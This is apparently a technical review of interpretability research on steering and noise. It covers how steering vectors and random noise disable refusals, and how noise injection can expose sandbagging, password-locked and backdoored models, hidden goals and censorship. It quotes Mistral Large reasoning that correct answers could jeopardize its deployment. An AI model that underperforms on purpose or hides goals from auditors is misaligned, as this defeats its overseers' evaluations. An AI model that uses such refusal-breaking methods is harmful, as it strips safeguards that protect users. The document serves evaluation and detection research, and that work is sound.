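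If many refusals depend on one direction, a single vector can disable them all. No single vector seems to do the same to true answers. A vector that makes a model say coughing stops heart attacks wouldn't obviously make it name the wrong capital of France. Fort's results for shared perturbations are consistent with this. But an attacker who fits a new perturbation to each question can force false answers about as easily as harmful ones, so true answers might be no more robust than refusals under that kind of attack.

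Li and colleagues tested how far the refusal direction explains their results. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effect on one of the two jailbreaks. That jailbreak became more successful with vectors that pointed against refusal and less successful with vectors that pointed along it. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed this relationship only for the other jailbreak.

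Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it to the model, much as Abbas and colleagues removed it from activations. This reduced the vectors' average effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, so the component did not account for all the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may occupy several dimensions, or that later layers may recreate the component they removed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method that instead learns a direction whose removal preserves both refusals and the vector's intended effect.

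The effect of random vectors is also hard to explain with a single refusal direction. In an activation with 4,096 entries, Gu and colleagues' noise would typically have moved the activation along that direction by less than 2% of its length, and half of those movements would have strengthened refusal. Yet noise at one layer produced harmful answers to more than 40% of requests. Deleting the refusal direction is an efficient way to break refusals, but evidently not the only way.

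### Starting rates, metrics and the choice of vector

In the Trojan Activation Attack results, refusals fell more than the truthfulness of free-form answers, even as a share of their starting rates. Refusals often start near 100%, so they have further to fall than truthfulness scores that start at 29% or 65%, but this doesn't explain the difference. Llama 2's rate of true and informative free-form answers fell by 16%, its refusals of toxic prompts by 83% and its refusals of harmful requests by 36%. Vicuna's rates fell by 14%, 96% and 98%. The truthfulness score fell the most only in Vicuna's two-option format, because the model had stopped giving informative answers.

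Part of the difference also comes from the metrics. Wang and Shu recognised refusals by phrases such as "I apologize", so a garbled reply to a harmful request would count as a broken refusal. They noticed that some of the harmful answers, such as poor code for composing spam, would be of little practical use. For toxic prompts, they also used a classifier to detect toxic content. The share of toxic responses rose by 58 percentage points on average, so most of the lost refusals on that test were probably real. AdvBench had no equivalent check.

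The choice of vector could be the main reason that perturbations reduce refusals more than truthfulness. Wang and Shu's basic method compares a chat model with one that lacks safety training, so it is well suited to finding refusal, which is one of the main things that training adds. The comparison may reveal little about what separates true answers from false ones, since both models learned most of their facts from the same pretraining. But for the two-option version of TruthfulQA, Wang and Shu used labelled true and false answers instead, and Llama 2's truthfulness score still fell much less than its refusals did.

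Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods on refusal and hallucination in *SteeringSafety*. They expressed each gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score, to correct for different starting rates, and discarded settings that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. The two methods that deleted a difference-of-means direction removed more than half of refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but not in Gemma 2 2B. Hallucination was much harder to steer. On factual questions from Wikipedia, Llama improved by roughly 50% with two of the methods, while Gemma and Qwen hardly changed.

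Siu and colleagues tried to break refusals in one test but to reduce hallucinations in the other. Breaking a behaviour may be easier than improving one, particularly if the model doesn't know the answer and steering can't bring it out. They therefore describe their result as specific to the directions they tested. To measure how fragile truthfulness is, they would have had to steer the models toward hallucination.

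They also suggest that vectors may suit refusal better than hallucination, because refusal has a sharp boundary and plentiful paired examples, while hallucination covers several different failures. For example, one of their tests asked models to answer from a passage that contradicted what they had learned, so models scored well by following the passage rather than their own knowledge. This skill is useful for summarising a document, but a vector that improves it does not necessarily make a model more truthful.

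A more basic difference is that refusal tests measure what a model is willing to do, while MMLU and TriviaQA mostly measure what it knows. Refusal is more comparable to the willingness to state a known fact under pressure, which MASK measures. Campbell and colleagues' patching experiment suggests that this willingness may be much easier to switch. A fair comparison, which none of the studies described here made, would apply the same vectors at the same strengths to harmful requests and to MASK's pressure prompts, and would count evasions and garbled text separately.

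### When steering toward truth weakens refusal

Comparing truthful answers with refusals assumes that a researcher can disturb one without the other, which is often not possible. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that two existing methods for making Llama 3 8B Instruct more truthful, including Inference-Time Intervention, also made it comply with more harmful requests.

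They then looked for a single direction that would show the same trade-off. They trained a very small addition to the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, restricting its effect to one direction. Adding this direction pushed the model toward false answers, and subtracting it pushed toward true ones. The table shows the results as percentages, with negative strengths for pushes toward truth. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and StrongReject, a similar test.

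| Strength | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject | Accuracy, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| −2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 15.6 |
| −3 | 27.9 | 40.9 | 20.2 |
| −4 | 68.7 | 61.3 | 23.0 |
| −5 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 26.1 |

At a strength of −2, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points and refusals were almost intact. At −5, accuracy rose by 11.7 points and harmful answers on AdvBench rose by 74 points. Nearly all of the gain in truthfulness came at strengths that also broke refusals. Refusal again changed much more than truthfulness, this time under the same vector, even though that vector had been trained on truthfulness data. This is probably the best evidence that the gap isn't just due to vectors designed for refusal.

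The steered model's higher TruthfulQA score and weaker refusals don't prove that truth and refusal share a mechanism. Large random perturbations also break refusals, and Mahmoud and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same size. Some of the steered model's harmful replies open with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited", a sign that steering was disrupting the text. Weaker refusal might also have caused part of the accuracy gain, if the model declined fewer TruthfulQA questions.

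To look for a shared mechanism, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how much the log-probabilities of a right answer and a wrong answer fell. A head supports the wrong answer if switching it off lowers the wrong answer's log-probability more. They repeated this with refusals and harmful replies in place of right and wrong answers, and found a notable overlap between the heads that support false answers and those that support refusal. Disabling the top 20 shared heads greatly increased the number of harmful answers.

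The last result shows that these heads matter for refusal. The evidence that they also carry information about truth is weaker, because both tests asked the model to reply with the letter A or B. Heads that help the model choose a letter could appear in both lists regardless of the question. Mahmoud and colleagues also limited the refusal test to requests that had already succeeded against the steered model, which could make overlap more likely. A test with written-out answers and a random set of harmful requests would be more convincing.

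The trade-off between refusal and truthfulness may be avoidable. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to refusal, then fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions while removing the part of each update that would alter those features. Harmful answers on AdvBench stayed at 0.58%, compared with 9.23% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA rose slightly, from 34.8 to 36.5. Protecting refusal did not make this model less truthful, but the training was not aimed at truthfulness.

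Siu and colleagues found a similar side effect when steering for a different goal. They steered Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting the text it had been given, and it also refused harmful requests less often. This happened even when they applied the vector only to prompts that resembled the ones it was meant for.

### "I don't know" and "I won't"

Refusal and honesty overlap most directly when a model doesn't know the answer, because the honest reply, "I don't know", looks much like a refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether models produce the two in the same way.

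The study uses 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. In each group, one prompt asks about something the model can't know, such as details about an invented person, and another makes a similar request that the model should refuse on safety grounds. The other two are harmless, answerable counterparts to these. Subtracting the mean activation for the answerable prompts from the mean for the declined ones, separately for each kind, gives one direction for "I don't know" and another for safety refusals.

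In six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions would have a similarity near zero. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along the line midway between the two, but this adds no new evidence because the figure can be calculated from the cosine similarity c as √((1 + c)/2). Even perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

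A probe trained to recognise safety refusals identified "I don't know" cases with 81% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on "I don't know" cases identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first determines whether to decline and then, in its last layers, determines why. When they added either the safety-refusal direction or the "I don't know" direction to the models' activations on answerable prompts, the models generally declined more often, though the effect was much smaller in Gemma than in Llama.

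Some of the overlap may come from the prompts. Son and colleagues used subjects such as personal data and computer security for both kinds of request so that the two would match closely. A model asked for an invented person's phone number might decline partly for privacy reasons, which would make its "I don't know" direction look more like a safety refusal. But the pattern held in a second set of prompts built from another benchmark.

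If refusing a request and admitting ignorance share a first step, an attack on refusal could also make a model less honest about the limits of its knowledge. Deleting the shared direction might lead the model to invent a phone number instead of saying that it can't find one. Son and colleagues added the directions but did not delete them, so they did not test this. An evaluator could test it by asking about invented people before and after deleting the refusal direction and counting the made-up answers. MMLU would not reveal the problem because every question has an answer and the model only has to pick from the listed options.

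## Random noise as a test for concealed knowledge and invented answers

Most of the perturbations described so far aim to degrade good answers, but random noise might also improve a bad one if the model encodes the correct answer and something stops it from giving it. To test for this, researchers use a technique called fuzzing. They add random numbers to a model's activations or weights, sample its answers, and look for any that reveal more than its usual answers do.

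Fuzzing relies on the assumption that concealment takes extra work. To give a false answer to a question it could answer correctly, a model has to detect that it should conceal something and then produce a plausible alternative. If noise disrupts these steps more easily than the underlying knowledge, some amount of noise should stop the concealment and leave the knowledge usable. Campbell and colleagues' study of Llama 2 70B gives this idea some support, since the lying model seemed to compute the true answer first and then reverse it within a few layers.

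The hypothesis predicts a different pattern for each kind of model:

| Model | No noise | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answers and gives them | Mostly right | About as accurate, or slightly worse | Accuracy collapses |
| Knows the answers and hides them | Often wrong | More accurate | Accuracy collapses |
| Doesn't know the answers | Often wrong | No more accurate, and the answers vary | Still often wrong |

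Unlike an optimised attack, random noise can't easily force an answer that the researcher picked in advance, because nobody chooses its direction. So when a model outputs a specific and unlikely fact under noise, the fact probably came from the model. But noise has a much weaker effect than an optimised attack of equal size, and it disturbs the model's knowledge as well as the concealment.

### Models that underperform on purpose

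*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) tested the hypothesis on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. Sandbagging on a factual test is close to lying, because the model gives answers it could have known to be false.

They added Gaussian noise to the model's weights, which changes its activations indirectly. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, replacing W with W + E changes the output by Ex. They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in a hundred small steps, measured accuracy at each step, and repeated this with five draws of noise. Above 0.01 the models became incoherent. The result for each test is the improvement ratio,

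φ = m/b,

where b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy at any noise level.

The models underperformed for one of three reasons. Some had a prompt telling them to answer incorrectly. Others were password-locked: their developers had trained them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The last, Mistral Large, had instructions to do its best, but while looking through files for the test it found a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. In the control condition, the note said it would not be deployed if it did badly.

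| Model | Reason for underperforming | Test | φ, normal model | φ, underperforming model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt | GSM8K (maths problems) | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompt | GSM8K | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Phi-3 medium | Prompt | AI2 (school science) | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt | MMLU | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | Developer's note | 30 GSM8K problems | 1.08 | 1.52 |

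Noise helped the underperforming version more than the normal one in every pairing of model and test. A simple classifier given only φ told the two versions apart with 96.2% accuracy, even for models outside its training data.

The most striking ratio in the table, 10.29 for Phi-3 medium, is not the best evidence of concealed knowledge. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model's baseline must have been below 10%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25% on the multiple-choice science test, so noise that merely scrambled the model's answers would have raised its score at least two and a half times without uncovering any knowledge. A low baseline also inflates the ratio in general, because a five-point gain gives a ratio of 1.07 from a baseline of 70% and 1.25 from a baseline of 20%.

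Results on GSM8K are more convincing, because its problems have numerical answers that a model is very unlikely to guess. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 100% under two of the noise settings, which luck is unlikely to explain. If noise had left accuracy at two thirds, the probability of getting all 30 problems right would be at most (2/3)^30, or about 5 in a million. Over the roughly 500 runs in a full sweep, the chance of even one perfect score would be well under 1%.

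The transcripts also changed. Without noise, Mistral Large sometimes reasoned that "providing the correct answer might jeopardize my deployment" and then answered wrongly. In the two perfect runs, it never mentioned the incentive. The noise may have disrupted a plan to underperform, as the hypothesis says, or it may have made the model overlook the note. Similarly, a model prompted to answer incorrectly will do better if noise makes it worse at following instructions in general. Tice and colleagues checked that prompt length didn't explain their results, but this doesn't rule out a general loss of instruction-following. A useful control would add a harmless instruction, such as to answer in French, and test whether the model still follows it when noise stops it from following the instruction to fail.

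### Noise in the activations

Another set of experiments added noise to the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 7 of 28. In one experiment, the prompt contained solved examples in which a small square always marked the correct option, followed by a new question in which the square marked a wrong one. Qwen usually chose the marked option, and when asked to explain its choice, it usually didn't mention the square. With noise, it mentioned the square more often. Even with noise, it never mentioned a square when the prompt contained none, so its mentions reflected what was in the prompt.

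Noise also made Qwen more likely to say Santa isn't real when a supposed four-year-old asked how Santa makes presents. When a prompt told the model to do arithmetic like a toddler who always makes mistakes, noise clearly helped it answer correctly if it had to answer at once, but only moderately if it reasoned step by step. Longer reasoning gives noise more chances to cause an error.

A password-locked model was much harder to unlock. The experimenter used a version of DeepSeek Math 7B that hid its ability to solve problems from MATH, a harder test than GSM8K. When the model chose the most likely token at every step, noise didn't improve its results on 32 problems. With ordinary sampling, even the best of 100 random vectors helped only slightly. Training the model on its best noised answers didn't help much either. Later, a method that searches for vectors with large effects on downstream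 layers found one that raised a password-locked model's score from 3% to 23%, so the activations did contain a direction that partly unlocked the model, but random vectors almost always missed it.

The same weakness appeared in an audit of a model with a hidden goal. When the auditors asked the model what might explain its odd behaviour, it revealed the goal in about 0.7% of answers with noise and about 0.1% to 0.2% without. At 0.7%, an auditor needs about 99 answers for an even chance of seeing the secret at least once, compared with about 460 at 0.15%. This helps if the auditor can recognise the secret, for example because it is a password they can try. It helps far less if the auditor has to pick out one true answer from a hundred replies, most of them false.

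One of the researchers who reported this result cautions against drawing broad conclusions from it. The developers had trained the model specifically not to reveal its goal, which may have given it something like a reflex to avoid certain subjects. Drunk people keep their reflexes but become worse at careful planning, and noise might affect models similarly. Noise would then expose a model that decides what to hide as it answers, but not one that avoids the subject automatically. The auditors also tried only one kind of noise, a single random vector added at every token in the middle layers.

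### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) is the hardest test of fuzzing so far. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A blue team then had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models. The blue team classified one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also train the models.

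The blue team didn't use noise during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so conditions were easier than in a real audit. The sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Their average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. For models that underperformed because of a prompt, the ratio was typically about 2.

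The difference between 1.094 and 1.038 is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to be useful. The ratios had standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen honest one only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Without its password, Cedar's accuracy rose by as much as a quarter when noise was added, both on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But noise often raised accuracy almost as much when Cedar had the password and was not hiding anything. Honest models often score below their best because of an awkward prompt or answer format, which researchers call under-elicitation. Random noise can sometimes correct this too, and the improvement looks the same as when noise reveals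 knowledge a model was concealing.

Training on one correct demonstration of a task did at least restore both sandbagging models' full performance on that task. But it had a related problem, because one honest model also gained 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, which led the blue team to wrongly suspect it. An evaluator who only wants to measure capability can train a model without knowing whether it was sandbagging. A test for honesty has to establish whether the model was hiding something, and neither method could do that reliably.

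### Secrets and censorship

Sandbagging tests mostly measure hidden skill, but Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built models that hide a fact and deny knowing it. One group was trained to give advice that fits a user of a particular gender but to say, when asked, that they had no information about the user's gender. Another group gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and a third model followed encoded instructions but refused to decode them. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret from the answers.

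The researchers added Gaussian noise to the residual stream at one layer. They tried a range of layers and noise strengths for each group and kept the best combination, but the noise still barely improved the auditor's guesses. Most of the small gain came from less coherent text that happened to contain a clue, such as an emoji associated with one gender. Sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, had a similar effect without changing the activations.

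Prefilling the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" worked far better, and exposed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. The prefill fixes only the form of the answer, so the model still has to supply the secret. The wording mattered a great deal, though. In preliminary tests on the gender question, where guessing gives 50%, ten openings scored between 45% and 88%.

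Cywiński and colleagues also combined noise with prefilling. On the gender and encoded-instruction models, noise consistently made prefilling less effective. On the secret-word model, they describe a marked improvement with noise, but across ten openings the best success rate they list rose only from 0% to 2%, with an uncertainty of 2.7 points. They attribute this effect to a quirk of the model, whose training had strongly suppressed the English secret word.

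The secrets in these experiments are artificial. Open models that Chinese developers have trained to censor political subjects are a more natural case. When asked about Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs, the Qwen3 models often state falsehoods but occasionally answer correctly, a sign that they know the facts. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. A second model counted how many of these facts each answer stated or contradicted.

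The only perturbation they report in detail is steering rather than random noise. They took the activations for identical true and false statements under two instructions, to be accurate and to be inaccurate, and used the difference of means as the steering vector. Nearly every technique they tried improved on the censored models' normal answers, but steering was not among the most effective. Three others did best:

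- **Continuing a plain text.** The researchers removed the chat format and gave the model a document in which a censored Chinese AI dodges the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it. The model then wrote the unbiased answer.
- **Examples in the prompt.** They put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one.
- **Honesty fine-tuning.** They trained the model to be honest on subjects that had nothing to do with Chinese politics.

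Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smaller of the two Qwen3 models. Over ten answers to each question, the censored model revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after. The fine-tuning data didn't mention the censored subjects, so these facts must already have been stored in the model.

The second technique suggests that the idea behind fuzzing is partly right, because even examples of ordinary conversation unrelated to truthfulness made the models more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that a long context disrupts the censorship without directly encouraging honesty. Noise is supposed to disrupt it too, but a prompt full of normal text does so without damaging the model's ability to write. The first two techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters.

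Anthropic researchers had reached a similar conclusion about simple methods in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, which compared techniques on five kinds of dishonest model. General honesty fine-tuning raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. To detect lies, they asked each model separately whether its own statement was true. This method had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement. Casademunt and colleagues found that censored models could recognise their own false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model could.

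More elaborate detectors have not clearly improved on this. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that detectors trained on examples of lies barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar kinds of lies. An evaluator with limited time should therefore try a prefill, a fine-tune or a direct question before trying noise.

### Why noise exposes some models and not others

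Noise has worked best when the prompt or a file the model had just read gave it a reason to underperform. It has worked poorly on most models whose developers trained the concealment into the weights. The reflex explanation fits this pattern, because a model that reads an instruction or an incentive has to apply it to each question, whereas training can make the wrong answer automatic. Taylor and colleagues suspect that this happened to Cedar, which the red team had trained to copy a weaker model's answers. They place Cedar between an honest model that underperforms and one that is scheming.

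If that is right, many of the negative results are weak evidence about lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or conceal information, and for most of them found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might now believe it, or might produce the sentence with no sense that it is false. Either way, the model would not be lying, so adding noise could not expose a lie. To provide a better test, Cooney and colleagues built 13 reasoning models and used their chains of thought to check that they held the hidden beliefs. Fuzzing those models would test the hypothesis more fairly than most experiments so far.

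The reflex explanation doesn't fit every result. Tice and colleagues' password-locked DeepSeek model had also learned to underperform through training, yet weight noise multiplied its GSM8K score by five. That ratio had a standard error of 1.7, and GSM8K is easier than the MATH problems on which activation noise failed. The two experiments also differed in the type of noise and in how the developers trained the model, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

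### Detecting invented answers

When a model doesn't know an answer, noise can't uncover one, but it may reveal that the model is guessing. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, use noise to detect hallucinations, by which they mean wrong answers that sound plausible. A common way to do this is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Liu and colleagues add noise to the model each time:

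1. Draw a vector ε of random numbers between 0 and a small limit α.
2. Have the model answer the question, adding ε to the output of the feed-forward network in each of the chosen layers at every token.
3. Sample the tokens in the usual way, so that the answer also varies by chance.
4. Repeat with a new ε until there are K answers, typically ten.
5. Group the answers that mean the same thing and compute their entropy,

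H = −Σ p_j log p_j,

where p_j is the share of the K answers in group j. If H is above a threshold, flag the most common answer as a likely hallucination.

Adding the same ε at every chosen layer stops the disturbances from cancelling out in the residual stream. It also amounts to running a slightly different model, because a feed-forward network normally adds a fixed vector, called a bias, to its output, and adding ε to that output is the same as changing the bias by ε. The method in effect compares answers from a group of similar models. If the answers differ, the original model's training probably didn't determine the answer.

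Suppose we ask a model ten times whether coughing can stop a heart attack. If all ten answers are "No", their entropy H is 0. Seven "No" answers and three "Yes" answers give H = 0.61, and an even split gives H = 0.69, the maximum for two possible answers.

The next table gives the AUROC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, with ten samples per question. TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, comes closest to measuring factual honesty.

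| Model | GSM8K, ordinary sampling | GSM8K, with noise | TriviaQA, ordinary sampling | TriviaQA, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514 | 0.571 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.659 | 0.725 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 | 0.785 | 0.759 | 0.778 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.740 | 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.772 | 0.793 | 0.734 | 0.751 |

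Noise improved the score by an average of 0.046 on maths problems but only 0.011 on trivia. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of the noise builds up over the many steps of a calculation, whereas a trivia answer is a few words long. The noise was small enough not to reduce the model's accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B got 23.6% of problems right without noise and 24.1% with it.

For factual questions, shuffling the examples in the prompt is a simpler way to get almost the same improvement as adding noise. Shuffling raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on TriviaQA from 0.774 to 0.783, and combining it with noise raised the score to 0.792. The choice of uncertainty measure matters more than either method. With ordinary sampling, a measure based on token probabilities scored 0.793 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.751 for the entropy of the model's answers with noise.

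### Why a confident falsehood passes

The logit gap shows why noise adds so little to short answers, and why it misses some errors altogether. Suppose a model prefers one answer to another by a gap D, and noise shifts the gap by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the shift is normally distributed, noise flips the preference with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−D/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With s = 1, a gap of 0.5 flips about 31% of the time and a gap of 4 flips about 0.003% of the time.

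Ordinary sampling also depends on D. It picks the less likely of the two answers about 38% of the time when D is 0.5 and about 2% of the time when D is 4. Both methods therefore respond mainly to D. Noise adds information only because s differs between questions, so some answers with a large D are still easy to disturb. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of entropy overlap only partly, with a correlation of 0.58 on GSM8K.

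The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. If a model has learned from its training text that coughing stops heart attacks, and the gap in favor of "Yes" is 4, it will answer "Yes" all ten times. The entropy of its answers will be zero, the same as for a model that correctly answers "No" all ten times. Noise can identify answers with small gaps, many of which are wrong, but it can't find errors with large gaps, which are likely to include popular misconceptions of the kind in TruthfulQA.

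A lie that holds up under noise also passes, because the answers stay consistent and the entropy stays low. If noise partly breaks the lie, the answers will split between the lie and the truth, the entropy will rise, and the method will flag the answer as an invention even though the model knows the truth. Under the fuzzing hypothesis, a change under noise is a sign of hidden knowledge, while Liu and colleagues treat it as a sign of ignorance. An evaluator with an answer key can distinguish the two by checking whether accuracy rises. Without a key, the pattern of answers might help. A model hiding a date, for example, should tend to switch to one particular alternative, whereas a model inventing a date should produce many. This can't work for yes-or-no questions, which have only one alternative.

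## What a changed answer does and does not show

Suppose a model correctly says that coughing can't stop a heart attack, then says it can after an evaluator perturbs its activations. The model may be lying. It may also have lost access to the fact, or be writing nonsense that happens to include the word "Yes". Or the perturbation may have forced that specific answer, as Fort's attacks did. The false sentence looks the same in every case, so the evaluator needs controls to distinguish these explanations.

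| Control | What the evaluator does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral belief question | Asks about the same fact in neutral terms, under the same push | Whether the model can still state the fact |
| Fluency and general-knowledge check | Reads the model's text and asks it easy, unrelated questions under the push | Whether the push has damaged the model generally |
| Random vectors of equal norm | Repeats the whole test with random pushes of the same length | How many false answers any push of that size would cause |
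| Universal perturbation | Uses one push for every question, including questions that played no part in finding it | Whether the push dictated particular answers |

### Lying or lost access

An evaluator can apply MASK's definition of a lie to a perturbed model by keeping the perturbation in place for both the pressured and neutral questions. If the model tells a client that coughing works but answers the neutral question truthfully, it still has access to the fact, so its statement to the client may be a lie. If it answers both questions falsely, it may have lost access to the fact.

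The neutral question can mislead because neutral wording removes only the pressure that comes from the prompt. A push that made the model lie about everything would make it lie here too, and the evaluator would wrongly record a lost fact. Using the model's belief from before the push would instead count every lost fact as a lie. To narrow the range between these estimates, the evaluator can try to recover the fact while the push is still on, such as by using a prefill or putting truthful examples in the prompt. If the model then gives the true answer, it had not lost the fact. A truth probe is a poor substitute, since Ghosh found that probe readings can track a false answer without doing much to cause it.

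Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which it is hard to tell whether a model withheld a fact or lost access to it, although the disturbance came from the prompt rather than from a perturbation of its activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-option test correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Features for harm and refusal had together turned attention away from the correct option. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the model still had most of the knowledge.

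It is less clear whether Haiku was being dishonest, because its 48.1% accuracy is about what guessing would give, and consistent lying would have pushed it far lower. But the same average could also result from Haiku reversing its answer on half the questions and leaving the rest unchanged. An evaluator could check by swapping the two options and asking again. A model that defaults to one letter will choose that letter both times, while a model that is avoiding the true answer will switch letters to keep choosing the false one.

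### Damage that looks like resistance

Incoherent text can make a model look more honest than it is. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) pushed five models toward specific wrong answers on 150 questions from PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. They compared each model with a version they had fine-tuned to detect such pushes. The original models gave the wrong answer less often, but this does not necessarily show greater resistance. At the strongest push, 55% of responses from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, while the fine-tuned version stayed fluent and tended to give the wrong answer.

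A model that writes gibberish 55% of the time can state a chosen falsehood at most 45% of the time, however susceptible it is to the perturbation. Evaluators should therefore report false answers both as a share of all answers and as a share of coherent answers.

The general-knowledge check should ask for written answers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A stable score on MMLU, the usual check in steering studies, therefore does not show that a model can still explain why coughing doesn't stop a heart attack.

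### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator picks 1,000 questions that a model answers correctly in a setting that gives it some reason to lie. The evaluator then adds a "dishonesty" vector to the model's activations and asks the questions again.

| Step | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Answered correctly before the push | 1,000 |
| Answered wrongly under the push | 300 |
| Of these, incoherent | 90 |
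| Of the rest, also wrong on the neutral belief question | 130 |
| Remaining candidate lies | 80 |
| Candidate lies under random vectors of equal norm | 50 |
| Excess over random vectors | 30 |

Without controls, the evaluator would report that the push made the model answer 30% of the questions falsely. After the controls, only 3% of the questions provide evidence that this particular direction makes the model lie. The evaluator also can't identify which 30 of the 80 candidates make up the excess, because the method compares only totals.

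Wrong answers caused by random vectors have to be filtered in the same way. If random pushes cause 200 wrong answers, of which 50 are coherent and contradict the neutral answer, the evaluator should subtract only those 50 from the 80 candidates. The search also has to be equally thorough. If the evaluator tried the dishonesty vector at 28 layers and kept the best, each random vector should get the same 28 attempts.

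One random vector isn't enough, because random vectors differ in their effects. Suppose eight of them produced an average of 50 candidate lies, with a standard deviation of 15. The dishonesty vector's 80 would be two standard deviations above the average, and about one random vector in twenty would produce at least that many. With a standard deviation of 8, the same excess would be much harder to attribute to chance.

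Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, set a strict threshold of this kind. They used eight random directions per model and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. That figure matches the two-sided 1% critical value of a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom. The wide margin is sensible because eight draws give only a rough estimate of the spread.

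### What a random vector leaves uncontrolled

Comparing a direction with random ones can overturn a promising result. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden triggers) in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to catch backdoored models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the model. The study didn't test whether truth probes fail in the same way, but its results are a reason to run this comparison on any good detector before using it to steer.

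If a vector has a larger effect than random vectors, its direction matters, but possibly for reasons unrelated to honesty. The vector might make the model more likely to say "Yes", sound confident or choose the first option in a list. To test for such shortcuts, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for surface features of their task, mostly related to quantity, and removed them from vectors based on instructions to take or avoid risk. The vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the model's behaviour. An evaluator testing honesty could do the same with directions for "Yes", option A and negation.

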